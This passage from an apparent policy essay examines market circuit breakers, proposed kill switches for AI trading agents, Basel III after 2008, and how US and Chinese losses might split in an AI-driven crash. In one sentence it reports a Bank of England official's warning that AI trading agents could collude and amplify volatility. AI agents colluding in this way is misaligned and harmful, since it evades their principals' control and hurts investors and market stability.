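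American exchanges halted all share trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as COVID-19 spread. Each halt came after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, and the index never reached the next threshold, 13%. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges and several industry advisers who wrote it were judging their own system, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without halts. On 16 March, the index fell 7% almost as soon as trading began and, despite the halt, ended the day down 12%.

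Academic studies reach mixed conclusions too. IOSCO cites older research in which halts failed to reduce volatility or worsened later price changes, and newer research that is more favorable on balance. A study of the Tel Aviv exchange in 1987 found that halts did not stop the overall decline but seemed to reduce price swings. On this evidence, halts seem to help with brief panics and mistakes, provided regulators choose sensible thresholds and correct them when they fail.

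### Kill switches for AI agents

The Bank of England has begun to consider similar controls for AI. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, asked in a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June whether markets need something like "circuit breakers or kill switches" to restrict or suspend all trading when malfunctioning AI sets off a crash (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. The Bank was already working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate how the design of AI agents affects herding.

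Even so, the speech was a change of position. Seers (2026) reported that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. In April it had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In September its governor, Bailey, publicly backed a kill switch for AI (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

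It is unclear how soon such controls will be necessary. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that could change quickly. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude and amplify volatility, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Human traders expected fear of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while, according to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*.

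A circuit breaker halts all trading once prices have moved a set amount, so nobody needs to know who or what is selling. A kill switch for AI would stop particular systems, so regulators would first have to identify them. MiFID II already requires traders to mark algorithmic orders, but the mark does not show whether the algorithm is a simple rule or a language model.

Stopping only the AI agents could also make a crash worse. In 2010 many firms' systems switched themselves off at about the same time, and some shares then fell to a penny because nobody was left to buy them. If AI agents did much of a market's buying, a kill switch would remove those buyers while people and ordinary programs kept selling. Regulators could avoid this by pausing the whole market first, but then the kill switch would add little to an ordinary circuit breaker.

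American regulators have considered other repairs. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) recounts a warning from Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, that heavy reliance on one AI model or data supplier could cause a financial crisis. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive technology in dealing with investors. Members of Congress complained that the rule defined this technology broadly enough to include spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

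Frazier also describes a plan from Albert Kyle, one of the economists who studied the flash crash. Traders would state how fast they were willing to trade, and exchanges would carry out each order gradually. A program could then no longer sell $4.1 billion of futures in 20 minutes by accident, as one did in 2010. Tyler Cowen, another economist, expects a growing variety of AI models to make herding less likely, and he favors more use of AI. None of the proposals had made much progress with regulators by late 2024. A crash could change that quickly, and the SEC could adopt several of them without another country's approval.

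### Why local repairs might be enough

The flash crash gave foreign governments little reason to demand anything from Washington. Most prices recovered the same afternoon, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and no large bank failed. A government that proposed a treaty would have had to give up some control over its own exchanges to prevent a repeat of losses that had mostly been reversed.

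National regulators also had the power they needed. Every order to buy an American share on an exchange must pass through a system that the SEC can regulate, even if the investor or the AI model is abroad. A country can therefore protect its exchanges against a foreign trading program without persuading the country where the program runs to act.

Circuit-breaker rules need frequent correction. The American price-band plan, which the exchanges first filed in 2011, had reached its eighteenth amendment by 2019. China abandoned its circuit breaker after four trading days. If a treaty had fixed either country's thresholds, regulators might have needed foreign consent to correct a mistake that was already doing damage.

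Countries can copy one another's trading halts without promising to. Canadian regulators, for example, link their market-wide halt to the American one, and Canadian share trading stopped along with American trading in March 2020. Countries have their own reasons to copy such rules, as Simmons thought they did with bank capital standards, because few investors want to use an exchange where their shares may suddenly sell for a penny.

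### When selling moves abroad or losses remain

A trading halt in one country can push selling into another. Suppose funds plan to sell $8 billion of shares in New York and $2 billion in London. If New York halts trading and half of the sales planned there cannot wait and move to London, London must absorb $6 billion instead of $2 billion. Prices in London may then fall far enough to trigger halts there too. IOSCO reports that the flash crash affected the Canadian market, and it cites a theoretical study in which circuit breakers made price changes worse on other markets.

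AI agents could strengthen this effect, because one agent can trade in many countries and switch between them within seconds. A British kill switch might remove an agent from London's exchanges while it kept selling in New York. Breeden saw the need for cooperation through the FSB and the G7, and said, "We shouldn't wait for a crisis to build the cooperation we need." But exchanges could solve much of the problem without a treaty by warning one another of halts and agreeing on when to reopen, as IOSCO recommends.

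Halts help much less against insolvency. If a fund owes $80 million and its assets are worth $78 million when trading stops, it still cannot repay its lenders when trading resumes. The halt may make matters worse if the fund must make a payment that afternoon and cannot sell anything to raise the cash. When Hong Kong closed its exchange in 1987, traders who had bet on rising prices could not pay what they owed, and the company that guaranteed futures trades needed a HK$2 billion rescue.

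The four halts in American stock trading in March 2020 did not end the fall in share prices. Prices began to recover only after 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary and announced new support for lending. A central bank can take such steps in its own currency without other countries' help. But if an AI-driven crash left a large international bank insolvent, people and companies in several countries would lose money, and their governments would have to settle who should pay for a rescue.

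## What the 2008 crisis produced and how far it bound states

When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, governments faced the question of who should pay. Lehman operated in more than 40 countries, which had no agreement on who would support it or how its creditors would share what was left. Dozens of separate insolvency cases followed, some lasting more than ten years.

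Believers in binding rules and believers in soft law both cite how governments responded to the 2008 crisis. Regulators agreed on stricter capital standards for banks within 27 months of the crisis, and most large economies soon wrote them into law. But no government bound itself by a worldwide treaty to make its banks hold more capital, and as of December 2026 the United States had still not adopted the last part of the standards.

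### From Lehman's failure to Basel III

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | Lehman fails. Three days later the Federal Reserve widens its lending of dollars to foreign central banks. |
| November 2008 | G20 leaders hold their first summit, in Washington, and agree on a 47-point plan for financial reform. |
| April 2009 | At their London summit, leaders create the FSB and promise $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy, much of it through the IMF. |
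| September 2009 | In Pittsburgh, leaders ask for new bank capital rules by the end of 2010. |
| December 2010 | The Basel Committee publishes Basel III. |
| 2013 | The EU and the United States write most of it into law. |
| December 2017 | The Committee completes Basel III with a second set of measures, which members later agree to apply from January 2023. |
| December 2026 | The United States has yet to finish its rules on the 2017 measures, and Britain's are due to start in January 2027. |

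Governments mostly built on what already existed. The FSB replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group that the G7 countries had set up in 1999, and added the large emerging economies as members. Basel III revised standards that bank supervisors had been developing together since the 1980s. This fits the condition Wilkinson and colleagues describe, that institutions already be in place.

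### How the Federal Reserve supplied dollars abroad

In the first weeks, the most important cooperation was between central banks. European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy American mortgage investments, and after Lehman failed, hardly anyone would renew those loans. The ECB could create euros for them, but not dollars.

The Fed got dollars to foreign banks through swap lines with their central banks. Suppose the ECB needs $10 billion. It gives the Fed euros of equal value at that day's exchange rate, and the two agree to swap the money back at the same rate on a fixed date, usually within three months. The ECB then lends the dollars to its banks and pays the Fed interest. If one of those banks fails to repay, the ECB bears the loss.

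The Fed opened two small swap lines in December 2007, to the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. By the end of October 2008 it had lines with 14 central banks and had removed the limits on four of them. Foreign central banks owed it more than $580 billion at the peak that December.

Each swap line the Federal Reserve opened during the crisis was a contract that required the borrowing central bank to return the dollars, but the Fed had no duty to offer one. It gave Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea lines of $30 billion each and did not ask for promises about bank regulation in return. It turned Iceland down, and it has never had a line with China's central bank. In 2013 the Fed and five other central banks made their lines permanent, and in March 2020 the Fed reopened its lines with the other nine central banks that had them during the crisis.

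### What members promised in the FSB's charter

Under Article 6 of the FSB's charter, member countries commit to implement international financial standards, undergo regular peer reviews, and take part in monitoring of whether they have done what they agreed. These commitments are only political, because under Article 23 the charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations."

Article 6 also directs the FSB to publish how well members keep their commitments, so a member that breaks one can expect the FSB to report it. The charter provides for no fines or court. Every member country has a seat in the FSB's Plenary, which adopts reports by consensus, so a country could in principle hold up a report that criticized it.

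### Basel III on one balance sheet

Basel III changed how much of a bank's own money has to stand behind its loans. The requirement depends on risk-weighted assets, which count safe assets for less than risky ones. Suppose a bank holds the following:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| Home loans | 800 | 50% | 400 |
| Business loans | 600 | 100% | 600 |
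| Total | 1,900 | | 1,000 |

The old standards required total capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, or 80 in this example. Up to half of that could be items such as long-term debt, which do little to keep a bank from failing. Only about half of the rest had to be common equity, which is ordinary shareholders' money and takes losses first. The bank could therefore operate with common equity of 20, or 2% of risk-weighted assets, and owe the other 1,880 or so to depositors and lenders.

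Basel III raised the minimum for common equity to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%, or 70 for this bank. If business borrowers default and the bank loses 25, about 1.3% of its total assets, it has 1,875 left. Under the old minimum it owes 1,880 and is insolvent, while under the new requirement it owes 1,830 and still has equity of 45.

That is about 4.6% of its risk-weighted assets, which have dropped to 975. The bank is above the 4.5% minimum but has used nearly all of its buffer. It can keep lending, but it cannot pay dividends or discretionary bonuses out of its profits until it rebuilds some of the buffer.

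The 2017 measures dealt with a weakness in the risk weights. Large banks may use their own models to set many of these weights, which gives them a reason to build models that produce low ones. If this bank's models halved every weight, its risk-weighted assets would be 500 and it would need only 35 of equity. The Committee decided that a bank's models could not bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. This bank's floor is therefore 725, which requires about 51 of equity.

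Basel III also limits how much banks can borrow, regardless of how risky their assets are, and requires them to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The largest banks must hold further capital. The FSB and the Basel Committee have identified 29 or 30 such banks each year since 2011.

### How the standards became law

The EU adopted the 2010 Basel III standards in 2013 through a regulation, which applies directly to banks in every member state, and a directive, which each member had to turn into national law. This made Basel III a duty between member states, because the European Commission can take a member to court for failing to apply EU law. But the EU owed no such duty to anyone outside it, and its legislators could change the text as they liked.

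In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued rules in July 2013 after public comment. They can rewrite the rules by the same procedure.

Domestic law also prevails when it conflicts with an international decision. In 2013 the FSB named the American insurer MetLife as important to the world financial system, before American regulators had made their own decision. Senator Richard Shelby later asked whether such designations reflected decisions "made first domestically", according to American Banker's *Shelby Questions Role of FSB in US Bank Policy*. The regulators designated MetLife in December 2014, but the company sued and a federal judge overturned the designation in 2016. The FSB stopped naming insurers in 2020.

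### What takes the place of a court

No court enforces these standards, so regulators rely mainly on criticism from one another. The FSB runs peer reviews, and since 2012 the Basel Committee has also checked whether each member has adopted its standards on time and whether the member's rules match them.

The Committee has criticized its most powerful members. In December 2014 it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest mark, partly because EU law exempted many derivatives trades with ordinary companies from a capital charge. The United States received the second-highest mark. The grade embarrassed European officials, but the EU kept the exemption.

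Investors had more influence on the banks. Basel III gave banks until 2019 to meet the full 7% capital requirement, but by about 2012 analysts were already asking what each bank's capital ratio would be under the final rules. A bank that looked weak by that measure could expect to pay more to borrow. Many large banks met the requirement years early.

Regulators can also shut out banks from countries with poor supervision. After the BCCI scandal, the US Congress passed a law in 1991 that generally requires the Fed to be satisfied with a foreign bank's home supervisor before the bank opens a branch. No bank from mainland China won approval under that law until China Merchants Bank did in 2007. The FSB tried something similar with whole countries, naming Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative in 2011.

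Exclusion works best against countries that need access to a larger market. No supervisor could sensibly expel every American bank just because the United States had missed a Basel deadline.

### The compliance record

Banks are much better capitalized than they were. Under the Basel Committee's new definitions, the common equity of large international banks averaged 5.7% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2009 and more than 13% by 2023, nearly twice the 7% in the example. Basel III explains only part of the increase, since several countries demanded more than it required and American stress tests also led banks to hold more capital.

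The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) finds that members have adopted most of the 2010 requirements, often well after the deadline. It also judges reform of the derivatives market largely complete. Rules for investment funds and other lenders outside banking are much patchier.

Two failures in March 2023 showed the limits of the Basel standards. Silicon Valley Bank did not have to meet the full 30-day cash requirement, because the Fed had loosened its rules for banks of that size in 2019, a year after Congress told it to ease its treatment of them. The standards apply to internationally active banks, so the United States had arguably not broken even a non-binding commitment. Credit Suisse did have to meet the standards, and it reported common equity of 14.1% at the end of 2022. It still needed a rescue less than three months later because customers had lost confidence and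 were withdrawing their money.

The FSB says the 2017 measures already in force helped prevent a worse crisis that spring. This is plausible, since few other large banks came under similar pressure, but the FSB is assessing reforms it promoted.

Those 2017 measures have had the most trouble. In 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital at large banks by about 16%. Banks campaigned against the plan, including with television advertisements, and regulators dropped it. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the replacement had no deadline, which would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get money to prepare. By 1 December the Fed was preparing to finalize the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The gap between American rules and the 2017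 measures is smaller than this history suggests, because the Dodd-Frank Act already limits how much American banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models.

The American delay spread to other countries. Britain postponed its rules by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The EU applied most of the 2017 measures in January 2025 but twice delayed the part on trading risk, eventually to January 2027, to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage. Canada, which had adopted the floor on banks' models, stopped raising it towards the agreed level. Each government had reason to fear that strict rules would send business elsewhere, as in the two-country game. This is good evidence that soft law weakens as memories fade, although all three governments delayed the standards rather than abandoning them.

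Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 loosening as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the FSB's review of these problems. His group counted 27 mentions of Basel III in G20 statements between 2009 and 2024, and calculated that the standards would be fully adopted nearly 20 years after work on them began. It found that members had carried out the reforms agreed soon after the crisis better than later ones. The group suggested that the crisis may have spurred governments to act, but noted that COVID-19 later drew regulators' attention away.

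The FSB (2026) wrote in its annual report that the review "has revealed a slowdown in implementation", and in March it promised to look for the root causes. The second report, which came out in October, covers how the FSB's own policy development could improve implementation, according to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*.

Another FSB review published in 2026 concerns who pays when a large bank fails. Since 2011 the FSB has asked governments to be ready to close such a bank by imposing losses on its shareholders and some of its lenders. A public fund may then have to lend the bank money temporarily so it can keep making payments. Wood (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that China and the EU, two of the three largest economies, are among those with a failing grade on these funds. Eighteen years after Lehman failed, neither could be sure of having enough cash ready for a similar case.

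### The treaties that did follow

The crisis did lead to some binding agreements, but on subjects other than bank regulation. In 2010, for example, the IMF's members agreed to amend its founding treaty so that they would elect every member of its executive board, as part of a package that gave emerging economies more votes. The US Congress did not approve the package until December 2015.

Tax havens signed many more treaties. Before the London summit, the large economies threatened sanctions against any haven that refused to share information about foreign account holders. To avoid a blacklist, each haven had to sign at least 12 agreements. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014) that havens had signed more than 300 by the end of 2009. The agreements were legally binding, and states accepted them within months, but they did less than governments hoped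 because many depositors moved their money to havens that had no treaty with their home country.

The third group came from the euro area's debt crisis, which began in 2010. Under a treaty of March 2012, 25 EU countries promised to write a balanced-budget rule into national law, and the EU's Court of Justice could fine those that did not. Germany and other creditors had strong leverage because a government that did not ratify the treaty could not borrow from the euro area's new rescue fund.

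In both the tax and euro cases, strong countries wanted a commitment and could punish or refuse to help countries that would not make it. No country had such power over the United States in 2008, and the United States did not use its control of dollars to demand a banking treaty from other countries. A crash can therefore produce binding rules quickly, but the states that write the rules may be the least affected by them.

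### Whether the system worked

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *The System Worked* (2014) that international cooperation helped prevent a second Great Depression. He looks at economic results, the policies governments agreed on, and how well institutions adapted. World trade fell by about 12% in 2009 but regained nearly all of that the next year, whereas after 1929 it shrank for several years. The G20 replaced the G7 as the main forum for economic policy, and regulators wrote Basel III much faster than Basel II. Drezner gives much of the credit to American power and to continued support for open markets among the largest economies.

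Eric Helleiner, also a political scientist, argues in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) that the crisis changed surprisingly little. In his account, the Fed's swap lines, which it decided on by itself, did more than the G20 to contain the panic. Governments mostly chose their own spending plans, and China announced its plan days before the first summit. The dollar kept its dominant role, and the new financial rules were still friendly to markets. American officials had presented the FSB as a fourth pillar of the world economy beside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, but Helleiner points to its small staff and lack of formal power.

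Drezner and Helleiner disagree less about the facts than about the standard for judging cooperation. Drezner asks whether it was good enough to avoid a disaster, while Helleiner asks whether it changed who makes the rules and how much force those rules have. Both can be right, since the swap lines, for instance, were effective cooperation that depended on one country's choice.

Trade slightly complicates Drezner's case. At the Washington summit, leaders promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year, but within about four months the World Bank found that 17 of the G20's members had restricted trade. The restrictions stayed small, probably in part because treaties already limited the tariffs most countries could charge, so part of the system that worked was binding law from long before the crisis.

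Events since 2014 count somewhat against Helleiner on bank capital, because a rise from 5.7% to more than 13% is a large change in how banks operate. But they support him on the power of states, because governments that were free to delay the 2017 measures did so, and the FSB could only report the delays.

### How long rules take

The 1974 failure of Bankhaus Herstatt is a useful comparison because regulators responded to it at very different speeds. Central banks set up the Basel Committee within six months.

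The particular problem that Herstatt exposed took far longer to fix. A bank that pays first in a currency trade may get nothing back. Herstatt's trading partners found this out when regulators closed it while it was still morning in New York. In 2002, 28 years after the failure, CLS, a company owned by large banks, began to settle both sides of such trades at the same moment. Central banks had pressed for a solution, but the banks built it themselves.

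The first Basel accord came in July 1988, 14 years after Herstatt, and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply. Its main cause, though, was the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, and the rules still took ten years from then to apply in full. The accord spread to more than 100 countries, but its risk weights were crude. A loan to a shaky company required as much capital as one to a very safe company, and banks learned to hold riskier loans within each category. The Committee replaced the accord in 2004 with Basel II, which relied more on banks' own models, and some countries had barely begun to use Basel II when Lehman failed.

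Regulators therefore tend to create a forum within months, agree on a standard within two to six years of the crisis, and need a decade or more to apply it everywhere. Banking, unlike AI, has changed slowly enough for old rules to remain useful, and the Basel Committee can keep revising them. In October 2026 it changed how it scores the largest banks, some of which had been shrinking for a few days around the reporting date to look less important, according to the BIS's *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026).

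### What an AI crash would share with 2008

A collapse in AI valuations would most resemble 2008 if lenders had financed much of the boom. The losses would then come from debt, and regulators would understand how they spread and could respond by raising the capital that banks must hold against loans to data centers. But insurers and investment funds would probably hold many of the bonds that financed the boom, and the post-2008 reforms are patchiest for those institutions. A fund that has to sell bonds to repay its investors can spread losses without breaking any Basel rule.

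Regulators agreed on Basel III quickly partly because they already measured capital and mainly had to argue about how much was enough. After a crash caused by trading agents, they would have no equivalent of the 7% capital ratio, because nobody has a comparable measure of how likely a group of AI models is to sell at the same moment. They might spend the first few years deciding what to measure.

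A cyberattack or a supplier's failure would have even less in common with 2008. Central banks could use swap lines to supply dollars to banks that were short of them, and this time five of the lines would already be open. But lending cannot restore a customer's lost records, and extra capital would only help the bank survive the cost.

Governments would enter an AI-driven crisis with better institutions than they had in 2008, but probably with less money and less will to regulate. In 2009 the United States wanted stricter capital rules and pressed other countries to accept them. When the Financial Stability Board met in June 2026, members worried about high government debt, which would make large rescues harder to pay for, and many were reviewing their own rules partly to help economic growth. A severe crash could change their minds about regulation, as the 2008 crash did, but it would also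 add to the debt.

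## Whether the United States and China would share the losses

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding rules are most likely after a crisis that hurts every major power. A collapse in AI shares might not do that, because Americans own far more of them than people in China do. A cyberattack on software that both countries use would spread the harm more evenly. The sell-off of November 2026 gives some idea of how losses on AI companies divide between the two countries, but it was too mild to show what either government would do in an emergency.

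### Who owns the shares

About 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances. Chinese families save mainly in property and bank deposits. When China's central bank surveyed urban households in 2019, housing made up 59% of their assets and directly held shares made up about 1%.

Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second most senior official, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the one after the dot-com boom would cost American households more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's national output. Investors in the rest of the world would lose more than $15 trillion, about 20% of their countries' combined output. She expected these paper losses to make Americans spend less and to take about two percentage points off American growth.

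Capital controls keep most Chinese savings at home. A Chinese resident can normally change only $50,000 worth of yuan into foreign currency each year and is not supposed to use that money to buy foreign shares. Funds that invest abroad need a government quota. Foreigners own only a few percent of mainland Chinese shares, so foreign funds that need cash in a panic have few of them to sell.

The Chinese state owns a great deal in the United States, including nearly $700 billion of government bonds in late 2025. Investors often buy these bonds when shares fall, so China's holdings could gain slightly from an AI crash, unless indebted hedge funds had to sell government bonds too. On 5 November, for example, Stanciuc reported that the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, which means their price rose.

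China's capital controls do not protect its exporters from a fall in foreign demand. Few Chinese households owned American mortgage investments in 2008, yet a senior Chinese official estimated that 20 million migrant workers lost their jobs as foreign orders fell. If an AI crash caused a deep American recession, China's economy would suffer within months.

### Who lent the money

Much of the money borrowed for American data centers comes from bond investors and private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks. In October 2025, for example, Meta arranged about $27 billion for a data center in Louisiana through a joint venture owned mostly by funds of Blue Owl, a private credit firm. If such a project failed, the losses would fall largely on insurers, pension funds and other investors, and some would reach banks that lend to the funds.

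Chinese companies have spent less. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. The large American technology companies committed more than ten times that amount for 2026 alone. The state also provides more of the lending in China. State-controlled Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years.

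State control of China's banks would affect when its losses appeared. A government that owns the largest banks can tell them to extend a bad loan, so a failed data center might weaken Chinese banks for years without causing a panic. In the United States, bond prices would reflect the damage within days. Even if the two countries eventually lost similar amounts, Washington might want an agreement at a time when Beijing still saw no emergency.

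### Suppliers, trading programs and attacks

An outage at a large American AI company would barely affect Chinese banks. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in 2024, Anthropic does not sell its models there, and Chinese regulators must approve chatbots before companies offer them to the public. When a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, American airlines cancelled thousands of flights, but Chinese airlines and banks mostly kept operating because few of them used CrowdStrike.

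Companies in both countries use some of the same downloadable models, such as Alibaba's Qwen. A downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer goes offline, so a shared outage is unlikely. A hidden flaw in the model could still cause trouble in both countries.

Herding by trading programs would probably also hurt one country much more than the other. In February 2024, Chinese funds that trade by computer lost heavily when many of them held shares in the same small companies and sold at the same time. The exchanges in Shanghai and Shenzhen suspended one of these funds, Lingjun, from trading for three days. American shares kept rising that month, and American regulators had no reason to get involved.

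Cyberattacks have more often hurt both countries. WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows, and in China it locked university computers and stopped card payments at filling stations. In November 2023, criminals attacked the New York brokerage of ICBC, a Chinese state bank and the world's largest bank by assets. The attack disrupted trading in US government bonds and left the brokerage temporarily owing $9 billion to an American bank, so ICBC had to send it money.

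A larger attack of this kind, made with AI, would come closest to the shared harm that Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind. But even if it hit banks in both countries, each government might suspect the other until investigators found the culprit. American officials have accused hackers working for the Chinese state of breaking into telephone networks and power companies, and China makes similar accusations against the United States.

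### The sell-off of November 2026

The biggest one-day fall in American shares came on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Democratic victories had raised the possibility that governments would force pauses in data center construction, according to CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). S&P 500 companies lost $3 trillion in value. The Nasdaq closed 11.9% below its October record, which put it in a correction (a fall of more than 10% from a recent peak).

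Shares slid again later in the month. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, was down more than 4% at one point and briefly stood 20% below its record close (The Korea Times, *Nasdaq sinks about 4%*, 2026). Buyers then limited the loss (Prior, *Nasdaq Plunges 4% Intraday Before Dip Buyers Rescue Markets From Steeper Losses*, 2026). There were also sharp rises, including one of more than 6% on 23 November. The index ended the month at 27,065, compared with an October peak of 31,361 (EconoTimes, *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak*, 2026).

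The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December, after the news about Nvidia's late filing and OpenAI's revenue, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was less than 1% below its close on 5 November, so despite a month of large swings, the index had fallen little further since its first loss.

Reporters attributed the sell-off to possible limits on data centers, doubts about AI profits, rising interest rates, and new American tariffs, not to AI trading programs. The sell-off concerned the value of AI companies, so it is no evidence of what governments would do if AI systems themselves caused a crash.

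### How the losses spread

Stock markets in countries that make chips lost the most on the day after the first fall. South Korea's Kospi index dropped more than 8%, triggering a 20-minute trading halt, and Japan's Nikkei fell 5% (AsiaOne, *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets*, 2026). Taiwan's main index lost more than 8% (Sinkewicz, *Asian stock markets plunge*, 2026), while the Shanghai Composite lost only 1.1%.

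Over the whole month, the gap between American and Chinese shares was smaller. The table shows how far each index had moved from its last close before the first fall.

| | S&P 500 | Shanghai Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Last close before the first fall | about 7,690 (4 November) | 3,690 (5 November) |
| After the first fall | 7,354, down 4.4% | 3,649, down 1.1% |
| 25–26 November | 7,020 at midday on the 25th, down 8.7% | 3,477 at the close on the 26th, down 5.8% |
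| 4 December | 7,297, down 5.1% | 3,619, down 1.9% |

Much of the later decline in Chinese stocks, however, had a different cause. On 17 November the Shanghai index closed at its lowest level in more than a year. RYT9's *Asia Markets* (2026), a Thai market report, attributed the fall to renewed tension with the United States over technology. The German report *Asien-Schluss* (2026) also mentioned tighter American restrictions that day, when South Korea's Kospi fell below 5,000. Investors in both countries lost money, but some of the losses in China resulted from American policy, which gave Beijing more reason to resent Washington than to cooperate with it.

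Chinese AI companies suffered from the American slump. On 6 November the main index of AI companies in Hong Kong fell 4%, and International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026) quoted the strategist Dilin Wu as doubting that China could "completely escape the fallout from Wall Street". Companies that sell to American data centers seem especially exposed. On 4 December shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for those data centers, fell 9% and 8%, while Cambricon and SMIC, which China relies on to replace foreign chips, fell less than 3%. One day's prices are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that an American slump would hurt China's exporters more than the companies Beijing most wants to protect.

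### Other countries with a stake

South Korea had lost far more than the United States or China. The Kospi passed 9,000 in June on enthusiasm for AI but had fallen to 5,527 by 15 October (Chan, 2026, *A deepened tech sell-off drags Asian stocks lower*). In November it dropped below 5,000, a fall of more than 44% since June. Japan is exposed through makers of chip equipment and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. SoftBank's shares fell 9.6% in a single day in October.

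European countries would lose mainly as shareholders. Foreigners held about $17 trillion of American shares in mid-2024, according to the US Treasury, and investors in mainland China owned only a small part of that. Norway's government fund, which pays for part of the country's public spending, has about half its money in the United States. Its managers estimated in 2025 that a collapse in AI shares could cut the fund's value by about a third.

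These governments would have good reason to ask for international rules after a crash. They could agree on some without the United States and China, but none of them can make either country sign a treaty. They might also want different rules. Norway could support strict limits on borrowing to buy shares, whereas South Korea and Taiwan, whose economies depend on the AI boom, would be unlikely to welcome a limit on building data centers.

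### What officials did about the sell-off

The Federal Reserve did not try to support share prices. Its policymakers and the European Central Bank warned of an AI bubble in November, but some Fed officials also suggested raising interest rates by half a percentage point in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). By 4 December traders saw about a 95% chance of a quarter-point rise at the Fed's meeting the following week. Central banks usually cut rates when they fear a financial crisis, so the Fed was probably more worried about inflation.

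China intervened on 27 November, when Premier Li Qiang called on the "National Team", a group of state-backed investors, to do more to steady the stock market. Shanghai shares rose 3.7% that day, according to ABC Bourse's *Chine* (2026). RYT9's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นจีน* reported that the effect was already fading a week later. South Korea's exchange halted trading automatically on 6 November under its existing rules.

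These were all domestic measures. The G20 apparently saw no need for an emergency meeting, and its leaders kept to their planned summit in mid-December. On 25 November, one of the worst days of the slide, the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners. The tariff on Chinese goods would be 20%, on top of about 25% from President Trump's first term.

Governments had little to cooperate on in this case, so it would be unfair to call it a failure of cooperation. Most of the shareholders' losses reversed recent gains, there were no reports of a large bank in danger, and no government wanted to promise to support Nvidia's share price.

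### Why a common loss might bring the two powers together

In a worse crisis, the two governments might need each other. Factories in China depend on foreign customers who can pay, and American companies depend on parts from China. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, China took part in the first G20 leaders' summit and joined the FSB the following spring. Although China had not caused the crisis, it had a great deal to lose if world trade collapsed.

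The size of each side's loss also affects how each sees a proposed agreement. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that governments worry about a rival's gains as well as their own. He expressed the value of an agreement to a state as:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose limits on borrowing by trading funds would spare the United States future losses of 3 and China losses of 1. The agreement is then worth 1 − k(3 − 1), or 1 − 2k, to China. China accepts if k is 0.25, because the agreement is worth 0.5, but refuses if k is 1, because the agreement is worth −1 even though it would save China money.

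If the limits instead spared each country a loss of 2, W − V would be zero, and the agreement would be worth 2 to China no matter how much it minded falling behind. This is a good reason to think evenly shared harm makes agreement easier. The United States could also even out unequal gains by offering China something else, such as lower tariffs, though in November it was proposing higher ones.

Nobody can measure k, and it probably depends on the subject. China may care little if American pension funds gain more than its own from safer trading rules. It would care much more about a rule that left American companies ahead in AI.

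### Why a crash might sharpen the rivalry

Either country might see a slump in the other as a chance to pull ahead. If private investors stopped paying for American data centers, China's state banks could keep lending to Chinese ones, and China's leaders might see no reason to accept limits just as their rival slowed down. American officials might expect this and support their own companies with public money.

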